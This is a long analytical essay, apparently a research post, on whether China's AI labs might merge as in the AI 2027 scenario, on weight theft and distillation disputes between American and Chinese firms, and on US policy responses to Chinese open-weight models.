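Investors have been willing to pay for such losses. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Zhipu was worth HK$51.8 billion at its issue price. Zhipu's exchange filing for November, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), shows about 488 million shares, listed and unlisted. On 27 November, 每日经济新闻's *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%* (2026) reported a share price of HK$350.4, which made them worth about HK$171 billion, over three times the value at issue. The filing also shows 20.14 billion yuan of bonds due in 2027, which holders can exchange for shares at HK$892.5 each. Holders have no reason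 to do so at November's price, so unless the shares recover, Zhipu will have to find the cash or new lenders.

Zhipu wanted to list in Shanghai but turned to Hong Kong after the securities regulator failed to respond, according to Caixin Global (2026). By June the policy had changed. Shen (2026) reports in *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* that the Shanghai exchange would now support "high-quality" AI firms with little revenue, and that MiniMax was preparing a mainland listing. A government about to merge its AI labs would have little reason to help them list separately.

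A stock market listing also brings in outside owners and disclosure rules, which make a quiet merger difficult. MiniMax's backers include Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, according to Maples Group, a law firm that worked on its listing. But Beijing has overridden shareholders before. In July 2021 it barred companies that tutored children in core school subjects from making a profit, and several firms listed in New York lost most of their value.

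New competitors were still arriving. Osawa's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all building language models from scratch. The Chinese counterparts are the game developer miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan, which is now competing with a laboratory it has invested in. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier champions with a Chinese "rotating cast of dozens". If the field shrinks to a few firms, as DeepSeek's founder expects, it would be because other firms failed in the market, not because the state ordered it.

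### Shared research and pooled computers

Chinese laboratories already learn from one another's published weights and methods and hire each other's staff. Their researchers are close together geographically, but they work for whichever firm pays them best. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, points out that all of China's frontier laboratories are within a two-hour flight of one another, and that firms such as ByteDance and Tencent offer millions to rivals' researchers. DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026) treats Moonshot and Z.ai, both in Beijing, as part of a cluster around the seat of government.

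Some public bodies encourage sharing. According to American Affairs, Hangzhou pays a company one million yuan for making a model open source and five million for a product used in manufacturing. Zhejiang Lab, founded in 2017, is a joint venture of the provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba. These arrangements are voluntary, and a firm can take part without giving a competitor its training code.

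The state has gone further with computing power. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes a platform that is meant to "centrally pool the nation's computing resources" and is connecting local platforms in 31 provincial-level regions. A top-level decision in April 2026 grouped the network with water, electricity and telecommunications. The network superficially resembles the data-centre project in AI 2027.

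China's national computing grid works in almost the opposite way to the project in AI 2027, where most new chips go to one site. More than 10,000 companies use the marketplace on the grid's platform, where over 200 providers sell computing services. Officials want computing to be as easy to use as a light switch and expect the work to take decades, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). The phrase "managed pluralism", from Yu's *China's Approach to AI* (2026), suits a system where the state organizes the infrastructure and many firms use it. The grid could still make a later merger easier, since officials would know where the computers were and would have some of the means to allocate them.

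Xinhua puts China's AI computing capacity in June 2026 at 2,185 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second), up 177% in a year. American Affairs equates 190 EFLOPS in Guizhou province with 47,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that rate, the national total is about 540,000 H100s, under a fifth of the three million in AI 2027. The conversion is uncertain because EFLOPS figures depend on the numerical precision of the calculations. A stricter convention would give roughly four times as many chips, still fewer than the scenario supposes.

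### Earlier champions

China has picked AI champions before. In November 2017 the science ministry chose Baidu to lead a national AI platform for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. It added SenseTime for computer vision in 2018 and ten more companies in 2019. People called the group the "national AI team", but its members remained separately owned, kept their own staff and computers, and continued to compete with each other.

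The ministry's choices didn't predict very well which companies would lead in language models. DeepSeek and Moonshot didn't exist when it drew up the lists. Alibaba, which was on them, did become a leading developer, but it was already one of the country's largest technology companies. Officials who remember this might be wary of choosing a single DeepCent. They might also conclude that the team failed because nobody made its members work together.

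Chipmaking in China more closely resembles the national project in AI 2027. The government set up a chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014 and gave its third phase 344 billion yuan in 2024. After the United States cut Huawei off from advanced foreign-made chips in 2020, Huawei worked with the state-backed manufacturer SMIC, which by 2023 was making an advanced processor that Huawei had designed for its phones. Public money covered costs that private investors might have refused to cover.

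Even so, the state kept supporting several chipmakers, including SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and many smaller firms. Some of that support was wasted. A large chip factory in Wuhan failed before it produced anything for sale, and in 2022 investigators opened corruption cases against several of the Big Fund's managers. Huawei's experience suggests that Beijing could change its mind if a foreign government cut off a supply the country needed, which officials would notice with little need to measure a technological gap. Chinese laboratories have lost access to the best chips, but they can still use published research and one another's models.

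PitchBook analyst Kaidi Gao told Lazarus that the state puts its money into chips, computing infrastructure and hardware because these are the problems money can most easily address. A new laboratory also needs unusual researchers and the freedom to try things, which are harder for a ministry to buy.

### What a merger would gain and cost

The scarcity of chips is the best argument for merging the firms. Suppose a laboratory has 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, Liang Wenfeng's estimate for DeepSeek. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and a third of those are useful, the laboratory gets about 6 × 10^23 useful operations a day. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the October draft, would occupy all its chips for about six months. A run of 10^27, the figure in AI 2027 for OpenBrain's model of late 2025, would take nearly five years. Five such laboratories could finish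 the larger run in about a year by pooling their chips.

The calculation overstates the benefit of a merger. Chips in different cities, some from Nvidia and some from Huawei, are hard to combine for one training run, although the scenario's collective partly avoids this problem by giving each campus a different task. The argument for merging also depends on how much computation a strong model needs, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have come within months of the frontier with separate and fairly small stocks of chips.

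Supporters of a merger can also point to duplicated work. In July 2025, Xi himself complained that local officials were all chasing the same industries, including AI and computing power. "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" he asked, in remarks quoted by American Affairs. Price wars add to the waste. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, according to Lin, and DeepSeek permanently cut V4 Pro's price by 75% two years later. Firms can't spend the money they lose this way on research.

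The same competition produced the models, however. DeepSeek's releases forced its rivals to cut prices or improve. A merged laboratory would lose that pressure and would make only one set of bets about what to try next. Xi's complaint was about provinces, which can specialize without companies merging. Guizhou, which has cheap hydroelectric power and no frontier laboratory, became a hub for data centres without Beijing telling it to.

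Local governments would probably resist a merger. American Affairs explains that officials win promotion by showing visible results in favoured industries, so cities compete for AI companies. They issue vouchers that typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost of renting computers, and Hangzhou has offered single vouchers worth up to $1.1 million. The Beijing government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) celebrated the listing of Zhipu (Z.ai) as the city's own achievement. In the scenario, researchers are due to move to Tianwan, in Jiangsu province. Hangzhou would lose DeepSeek, and Beijing would lose Moonshot and Zhipu, to a province where none of them is based. Xi could overrule the cities, but doing so would use up some of his political influence.

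Firms don't obviously need the state's money either. Lazarus puts the total value of Chinese AI deals at $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, and DeepSeek's two funding rounds in 2026 came to about twice that, mostly from private investors. But Chen reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. That figure covers every industry, but it suggests that a laboratory without DeepSeek's reputation would have few sources of funding except the technology giants and the state.

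### Would a small gap be enough?

1a3orn doubted that Chinese leaders would nationalize the industry over a gap in algorithms that they could barely see. Officials have since become better at seeing it. The October draft would require them to track the world's ten most capable models, and the July talks showed that they were following Anthropic's Mythos. But most measurements in 2026 put the best Chinese models a few months behind the best American ones, and the gap had been narrowing. Chinese leaders would therefore find it hard to justify breaking up the existing arrangement.

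A sudden widening of the gap with American models might be more likely to persuade China's leaders to merge the firms. If American laboratories began to improve their models much faster by using AI for research, as happens in AI 2027, a six-month lag could come to mean a very large difference in ability. Even then, a merger isn't certain. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), Chinese AI policy has swung between growth and control as leaders' view of China's own strength has changed. Leaders who felt behind would presumably choose whatever promised faster growth, and they might decide to give the existing firms more money and fewer rules.

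Kokotajlo replied that nationalization could be light, with companies using one another's models and secrets but otherwise carrying on as before. This makes the scenario much easier to believe, because it avoids most of the drawbacks of a merger. The laboratories already share some of their work, so they would mainly gain access to unpublished training code, data, failed experiments and closed models such as ByteDance's. ByteDance has the most to lose and the least to gain from this, so the state would probably have to force it to take part.

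### Signs to watch for

Further state investment would be weak evidence of a merger, because the state has been buying shares for years while competition grew. A state rescue of Zhipu in 2027 would also be ambiguous evidence, given its bonds. The terms of an investment matter more than its size. The Next Web suggested watching whether state investors in DeepSeek obtained governance rights. A right to decide where its computers or researchers go would be a real change.

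Chip allocation is probably the best early sign of consolidation. Huawei decides how many of its chips each laboratory gets, and China Mobile could do something similar with its servers. If most new chips began going to one laboratory or site while rivals' orders went unfilled, the third degree of consolidation would have begun, whatever officials called it. Outsiders could see part of this in new data centres and in complaints from firms that were denied chips.

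Compulsory research sharing, the scenario's first step, would be much harder to detect. Several laboratories might adopt the same unpublished method within weeks of each other, or closed firms' techniques might appear in their competitors' models. Poaching researchers can produce similar results, so one such case would prove little. Researchers moving between companies by assignment, with no change in pay and no public recruitment, would be stronger evidence.

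A full merger could hardly stay secret, because Zhipu and MiniMax would have to disclose any takeover to the Hong Kong exchange. AI progress has been slower than AI 2027 supposed, so the absence of signs of a merger in December 2026 is stronger evidence against the scenario's dates than against the mechanism it describes.

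## Theft and copying of American models when Chinese models are open

The Chinese project in AI 2027 depends on both a merger and stolen weights. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that China could speed up its AI research by nearly 50% if it stole Agent-1, the model that helps OpenBrain with its research in early 2026. Chinese spies wait and steal Agent-2 a year later. In reality, China's leading firms are months behind the Americans and publish many of their best models, which affects both how much China would gain from a theft and what anyone could do with the stolen weights.

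### What a thief would gain

The 50% figure matches the speed-up that Agent-1 gives OpenBrain, so a thief with no useful AI would work about 1.5 times as fast. A thief that already has a good model gains less, because the theft only replaces that model with a better one. If the stolen model multiplies the pace of research by *s* and the thief's own model multiplies it by *m*, the theft speeds the thief up by a factor of *s*/*m*. For example, if the thief's own model already makes its research 1.3 times as fast, Agent-1 would add only about 15%.

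The later theft in AI 2027 is of Agent-2, which could triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by January 2027, while the latest version of Agent-1 could double it. A country with no useful AI would triple its own pace by stealing Agent-2, and a country that already had a match for the latest Agent-1 would go 1.5 times as fast as before. That is still a large gain, and the Chinese leaders in the story want it even though DeepCent is only about six months behind.

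Whoever steals the model still needs chips to run it. OpenBrain gets its speed-up by running thousands of copies of its model. A lab with DeepSeek's roughly 20,000 chips could run far fewer, and would have to take chips away from training to do it.

None of this depends on whether Chinese firms publish their weights. A secretive DeepCent with a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro would gain as much from stealing Agent-2 as an open Moonshot would. Being close behind is what lowers the gain, and openness matters mainly because it may have helped the Chinese firms get close. Kai-Fu Lee, who used to run Google in China and founded the AI company 01.AI, compares them to a study group in which everyone builds on everyone else's public releases. The Takshashila Institution quotes his estimate that Chinese companies spend less than a tenth of what the top American companies spend on training, and produce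 models 90% to 95% as capable, six to nine months behind. (Nobody has an agreed way to measure "90% as capable", so this is closer to an impression.)

China's weaker laboratories have less to gain from stealing an American model because they can download K3.1 Pro's open weights. A theft would give them only the capabilities that K3.1 Pro lacks.

### Publishing a stolen model

A company whose business depends on publishing weights would risk detection if it released stolen ones. The original owner could compare the published weights with its own, and further training may not remove every similarity.

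In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that one of Huawei's Pangu models closely matched a Qwen model from Alibaba, another Chinese company. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), Huawei's laboratory replied the next day that it had developed the model independently and had not built it by further training someone else's. HonestAGI could compare the models without either company's help because both had published their weights. Outsiders couldn't do this with a stolen American model because they wouldn't have the original weights. But OpenAI or Anthropic could compare any suspicious Chinese release with their own models on the day it came out.

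If the theft were exposed, the Chinese firm would lose foreign customers and probably face sanctions. The Americans would also learn which model they had lost and tighten their security. In AI 2027, DeepCent doesn't have this problem because it keeps Agent-2 on a campus with no outside connections and uses it only for research.

The open release of Chinese models protects American companies from theft less than it might seem to, because a firm could keep a stolen model private, use it to write code and test ideas, and publish only its own models. It could even train those models on the stolen model's answers. Outsiders would then see a Chinese model that resembled an American one, as they already do, and would attribute the resemblance to distillation, the usual explanation.

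### What American firms and other countries get

As long as Chinese firms publish their weights and methods, American firms don't need to steal them. An American engineer can examine DeepSeek's weights and try out its methods, as Andrew Carr did with V2. China's commerce ministry claims that many American AI companies have trained their own models on Chinese ones. It named none, but DeepSeek's licence allows such training, so an American company would have little reason to hide it.

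Each side therefore learns from the other's models. Americans get the weights of Chinese models, while the Chinese get at most the answers of American models, though those answers are more useful because the American models are stronger. AI 2027 leaves out what Americans learn from Chinese models.

Open weights also let the American government learn things that it would otherwise need spies to find out. CAISI could measure how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed American models because it could run the model itself. If a theft greatly improved a Chinese firm's models, and the firm kept publishing its best work, tests would show the improvement within months. In AI 2027, each government has to guess what the other has.

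If open models are four or five months behind closed ones, as K3.1 Pro may have been when its weights came out, criminals and smaller governments can wait that long and download an equally capable model for free instead of stealing a closed one. Waiting works less well where open models are weaker, as Kimi K3 was at hacking, the ability that criminals would most like to steal.

Open Chinese models may do little to reduce theft by criminals. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's security by mid-2026 can withstand the best criminal gangs but not a determined state. If real companies are similarly secure, free models mostly remove a motive from people who couldn't have carried out the theft, while giving them much of the capability they wanted.

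### The dispute over distillation

American companies' public accusations against Chinese laboratories have been about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, without obtaining its weights. Companies commonly distill their own models, and Anthropic and OpenAI both do this to make smaller, cheaper versions. They object to competitors distilling their models in secret, on a large scale and against their terms of service.

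The law treats distillation quite differently from stealing weights. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, reports that distillation isn't illegal and is common in other countries. Kevin Wolf, who used to run export controls at the American commerce department, says in Osmonbekov's *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026) that querying a model through an API "is not exporting the model".

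OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out in January 2025. In February 2026 it sent the House of Representatives committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work. Bloomberg saw the memo, and Taipei Times (2026) carried its story. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named three firms and gave numbers. In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators about a fourth firm, Alibaba, according to Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

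| Firm accused by Anthropic | Date of accusation | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | over 28.8 million |

Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across the first three cases and almost 25,000 in Alibaba's. It said Alibaba's campaign ran for 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June, which works out at an average of 640,000 exchanges a day. In October it added that Zhipu (Z.ai) had distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models.

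Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, told the same House committee in April 2026 that Google and xAI had also accused Chinese firms. That month Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, issued a memo accusing entities in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In July he accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable to make Kimi K3. But Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on OpenAI's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

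Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and the Moonshot accounts to senior staff. It published its conclusions and some examples but not the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. It has a commercial interest in making these accusations, since cheap Chinese models compete with Claude, and a political one, since it supports chip controls and argues that distillation at this scale needs advanced chips. However, inventing an accusation against Alibaba in a letter to the Senate would be very risky.

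### The Chinese replies

Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment. The most detailed reply came from the Chinese Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), dated 27 July. The spokesperson said the American accusations lacked "any actual evidence", had no legal basis and amounted to a double standard. The translators, at the Washington research centre CSET, point out that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese firms had distilled American models while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries. Both claims could be true, but the ministry would have little need for the second if it were confident of the first.

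The ministry also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after the American ones to be copies. This has some force for K3. Anthropic had released Fable by June, Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, and nobody trains a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch in a few weeks. But a developer could use an American model's answers in the last stage of training, or use answers from older Claude models throughout training. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

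Chinese academics tend to treat the accusations as a pretext. A commentary from Fudan University described the April memo as part of a new round of technology controls carried out "in the name of distillation".

Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026) reports that from 10 July Alibaba required employees to uninstall Anthropic's models and agents, including Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, and to use its own assistant, Qoder, instead. An Alibaba insider cited the risk of a backdoor, after Anthropic acknowledged hiding code in Claude Code to track certain users. Chen's *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code* (2026) adds that Alibaba classed Claude Code as high-risk software after a full assessment.

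Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Alibaba's ban would make little sense unless some staff had been using it anyway. Ordinary programming would explain their use just as well as distillation. Some of Alibaba's engineers were probably getting a little of the help that China steals Agent-1 to get in AI 2027, but without theft. Alibaba's management apparently thought that Qoder was a good enough replacement, or that the risk of an American company watching its engineers outweighed the loss of Claude. Western companies that use Chinese models have a similar worry, but they can avoid it by running the open weights on their own machines, which Alibaba can't do with Claude.

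### How much distillation contributes

Anthropic claims that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Just Security, an online forum on security law, similarly argues that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Neither estimates how much the American models contributed.

Counts of exchanges don't help much, because an exchange can be one short question or a long piece of programming. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had refused paid traffic from distillers amounting to trillions of tokens. That isn't trivial, since DeepSeek trained V3 on about 15 trillion tokens, but much of the refused traffic was presumably text sent to Claude and not Claude's answers.

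许 also describes a test by Anthropic. A model distilled from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, when trained on the fullest data, and 71.8% when trained on a reduced form of the same data. The fuller data cut the failure rate from 28% to about 20%. The test measures how much a copier loses when Anthropic withholds part of the data. Measuring what distillation adds would require the score of the same model trained without Claude's help.

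Resemblance between models is weaker evidence of copying. The Takshashila Institution mentions that Kimi K3 has identified itself as Claude, and that Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave more alike in agent tasks than some pairs of Claude models do. But a model can pick up Claude's name from the many Claude conversations on the internet. And Moonshot released the first K2 in July 2025, about two months before Sonnet 4.5 came out, so unless the comparison used a later K2, Moonshot can't have copied Sonnet 4.5, though it could have copied an earlier Claude.

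The American government's own case implies a limit to what distillation achieves. Kratsios warned in his April memo that distilled models appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. CAISI's uneven results for DeepSeek V4 Pro are consistent with such a limit, though training towards public tests would explain them just as well.

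The best recent evidence comes from what happened after American companies made distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, estimated that new measures had cut the data distillers obtain by 90% to 99%. Six weeks later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion parameters. One of its two anonymous sources said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly to blame. The claim contradicts the ministry's denial, and people close to Z.ai have little to gain by making it, so it deserves some weight even from a single source.

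Z.ai nevertheless released GLM-5.4 that same week. It was built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai claimed that a new design let the model match others three or four times its size. Moonshot, which Anthropic had accused in February, released K3.1 Pro in October, after Anthropic had begun to introduce its new measures, though most of the training probably took place before those measures began.

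If distillation is the main source of Chinese progress and Anthropic's figures are right, the capability lag should grow noticeably in the first half of 2027. That growth would be hard to attribute to distillation alone, because an American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese firms' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects that losing this computing power altogether would stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, whatever happened to distillation. It would be more informative if the lag did not grow, because both measures should increase it.

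### Spies and unreleased models

The open releases by DeepSeek and Moonshot are evidence about companies, but the Chinese state runs the intelligence services, and it can encourage firms to give models away while also ordering thefts from American labs. In AI 2027, Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years and were stealing its algorithmic secrets long before they took any weights. The reasons firms give for publishing their models would not make such spies stop.

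Chinese state bodies are interested in American models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters story, found from more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that military researchers had trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This is another case of distillation, and the researchers described it in public documents, so it is little evidence of what happens in secret operations. It does suggest that the armed forces want more than Chinese firms' free models provide.

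The gain from theft also depends on which American model the spies can reach. Suppose Chinese open models fully match whatever American companies sell to the public, and that in early 2027 this is the latest Agent-1, which doubles the pace of research. Stealing Agent-1 would then gain China nothing, while stealing Agent-2, which OpenBrain keeps to itself, would make Chinese research 1.5 times as fast. In March 2027 OpenBrain also withholds Agent-3, which quadruples the pace of research, and stealing it would double China's pace. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the gap between internal and public models to widen, since they think companies will use their best models internally and tell the public less and less. As American companies hold back more, a small Chinese lag behind public American models becomes weaker evidence about the motive for theft.

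American companies have begun to hold models back. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic let only selected partners use some of its strongest models, under a programme to help makers of critical infrastructure fix software flaws. Chinese firms can't distil a model they can't query. Defences against distillation also make it harder for them to copy American models. If these defences work as well as Anthropic says, they take away the cheapest way of learning from American models, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. That is no reason for Anthropic to drop them, but companies that adopt such measures would also need to guard their weights better.

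A state that stole an unreleased model would then have to choose who gets it. In AI 2027 the choice is obvious because China's AI companies have already merged. In reality, China has a dozen rival firms. Their engineers change jobs for large pay rises, some of the firms have foreign shareholders, and most publish detailed technical reports. The more firms received the weights, the sooner somebody would leak them. The safest course would be to give them to one laboratory or military institute and forbid it to publish anything that might reveal them.

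That laboratory might not need much persuading to keep its models closed. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, said in March 2024 that if he had a leading model, open-sourcing it "would very likely be irrational", and that only laggards would do it. Moonshot began publishing its main models the following year, while it was still behind. A theft that put one Chinese firm ahead could therefore end that firm's openness while its competitors went on publishing. In AI 2027, by contrast, the state closes off its AI industry before it steals Agent-2.

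## How American firms and officials responded to Chinese open models

Many American companies were already using Chinese models while officials in Washington argued about what Chinese laboratories had copied. In the week that Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that the five most-used models on OpenRouter, by weekly tokens, were Chinese open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. None came from Moonshot, so the shift was under way before K3.

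OpenRouter covers only part of the market. Its customers are developers who want to compare models and switch between them, and they probably care about price more than most. Its figures leave out a bank's use of OpenAI under contract, or a company's use of Qwen on its own servers. Token counts also don't measure revenue. At The Economist's prices, one task on Anthropic's Fable costs as much as nearly 70 on DeepSeek's best model, so DeepSeek could lead easily on tokens and still earn little. In Dunivin's count of scientific papers, OpenAI's models were still well ahead of the Chinese open ones.

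Two House committees asked companies directly about their use of Chinese models and got documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the three were using the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. In their November report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China concluded that such use is already widespread but hard to track, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the committees presumably picked them because they already suspected them of using Chinese models.

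### Prices, profits and investment

In 2025 the LessWrong writer 1a3orn suggested that free Chinese models might hurt American AI by cutting profits and then investment. An investor who spoke to Axios expected open models eventually to handle 95% of companies' queries, leaving 5% for OpenAI or Anthropic. A company that sends 1,000 tasks to Fable at $2.75 each pays $2,750. If it keeps the 50 hardest on Fable and moves the other 950 to DeepSeek's model at $0.04 each, it pays Anthropic $137.50 and the host of DeepSeek's model $38. Anthropic would need 20 times as many hard tasks from that customer to earn $2,750 again.

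Because demand has been growing quickly, closed firms can lose market share and still sell more. Use of American models on OpenRouter was still rising in June, though more slowly than use of Chinese ones. Not every American firm responded with lower prices. On 13 August, DeepSeek released the official version of V4 Pro and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6, a closed model. Lv puts DeepSeek's price at under a seventh of Grok's for broadly similar performance.

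The effect of lower prices on investment is harder to see. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios points out that their valuations depend on frontier AI staying scarce. But *AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter, reports that about two weeks after K3's announcement, Nvidia was in talks to guarantee $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre project in Ohio that might cost over $500 billion in all. OpenAI evidently still planned to build after K3. The guarantee is ambiguous evidence of OpenAI's financial health, since a company that could borrow cheaply on its own wouldn't need one, and Nvidia's shares fell 5% on the news. Talks in July also can't show how lower prices will affect spending in 2027.

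The House chairmen describe the threat as unfair pricing, in which the leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with state support and charge prices that Americans struggle to match. This description fits Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax, which lose a lot of money, much better than it fits DeepSeek, whose founder says it charges about six times its costs. If he is right, American firms can't expect DeepSeek's prices to rise when the subsidies run out.

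Total American investment would not necessarily fall if closed laboratories earned less, because cheap models still need chips and servers. Some of the companies that sell this hardware began funding their own open models.

### The American open models

Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released an open-weight model the week K3 was announced, and Nvidia was expanding its own open family, Nemotron. In August Meta released the open-weight Muse Glimmer and said it would also publish the weights of its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2. Reflection AI, another start-up, released its open-weight model Beam in early October. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time. Nvidia had invested about $800 million in Reflection and was discussing a larger stake or hiring its core team, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight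 Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou Zhou, 2026). Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo, in December.

Nvidia, Meta and Amazon can afford to release free models because, like Alibaba, they earn their money from other businesses, including chips, advertising, shopping and cloud services. Thinking Machines and Reflection have no such income and depend on investors or on selling services around their models, so they are less certain to keep those models open.

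Chinese competition seems to have shifted some American money from models that companies sell to models they give away, but it hasn't produced an American open model as good as Kimi. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was almost twice as far behind the leading closed models in early December as Kimi K3.1 Pro was.

### The push for a ban and the open letter

K3 also revived an argument inside the Trump administration. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (20 July 2026), officials had considered several restrictions in 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, an export blacklist, and drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. Security agencies considered a public warning. The White House looked at an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and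 accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked all of these measures, but by July 2026 some of them had left.

An interagency committee approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* reports that the administration then held back, wary of escalating tensions. Listing might not have achieved much anyway, because it hurts a company that needs American chips far more than it restricts model weights that are already online. Axios describes listing as effectively cutting off American access without a licence, yet Zhipu is already on the list, anyone can download its weights, and the rival coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have built its models into their products, as Just Security notes.

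On 24 July, four days after the reports of a revived ban, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of these first signers sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, joined over the weekend, but Anthropic did not sign. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, including DoorDash, which the House committees were investigating.

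The signers argued that open weights let small firms and universities build on advanced models, keep prices down and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared data and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions". They conceded that a developer loses control of a model after releasing it and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models of comparable ability because attackers already use advanced AI, and that outsiders can find faults in an open model that they would miss in a closed one. They defended distillation as an ordinary technique but accepted that unlawful extraction from closed models deserves a targeted legal response.

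Mowshowitz thinks the signers mostly wanted cheaper inputs for their own customers. If models are nearly free, people have more to spend on Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud, and neither firm was offering to open its own core products. That is a fair point about motive, but the signers could still be right. His objection to the safety argument is stronger. Volunteers can read open-source code, find a bug and fix it for everybody, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

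Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that his company had never sought a ban on open weights, and that banning Chinese models in America wouldn't address the risks that worry it most. He asked for chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, gave a conflicting account, writing that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open competition. An anonymous source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies had proposed a ban every three to five months. The source didn't name the laboratories, so Amodei may be right about Anthropic. But compulsory testing before release could stop some open releases, and Sacks's side would call that a ban.

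### What Washington did instead

In early August the White House settled on a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models to the government before release. The framework explicitly excludes open models that developers have already released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings concluded that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models". Officials were tougher on how the Chinese firms had built their models. The Commerce Department was investigating whether Moonshot and others had access to advanced American chips, and talks about blacklisting Moonshot were preliminary, according to Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*.

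In September American security agencies issued a public advisory about distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six firms of distilling American models, including StepFun, which American companies had not named, and calls distillation the core of the firms' development strategy. It recommends ways for American laboratories to protect themselves, whereas the kind of warning that agencies had considered in 2025 would have told American customers to avoid Chinese models.

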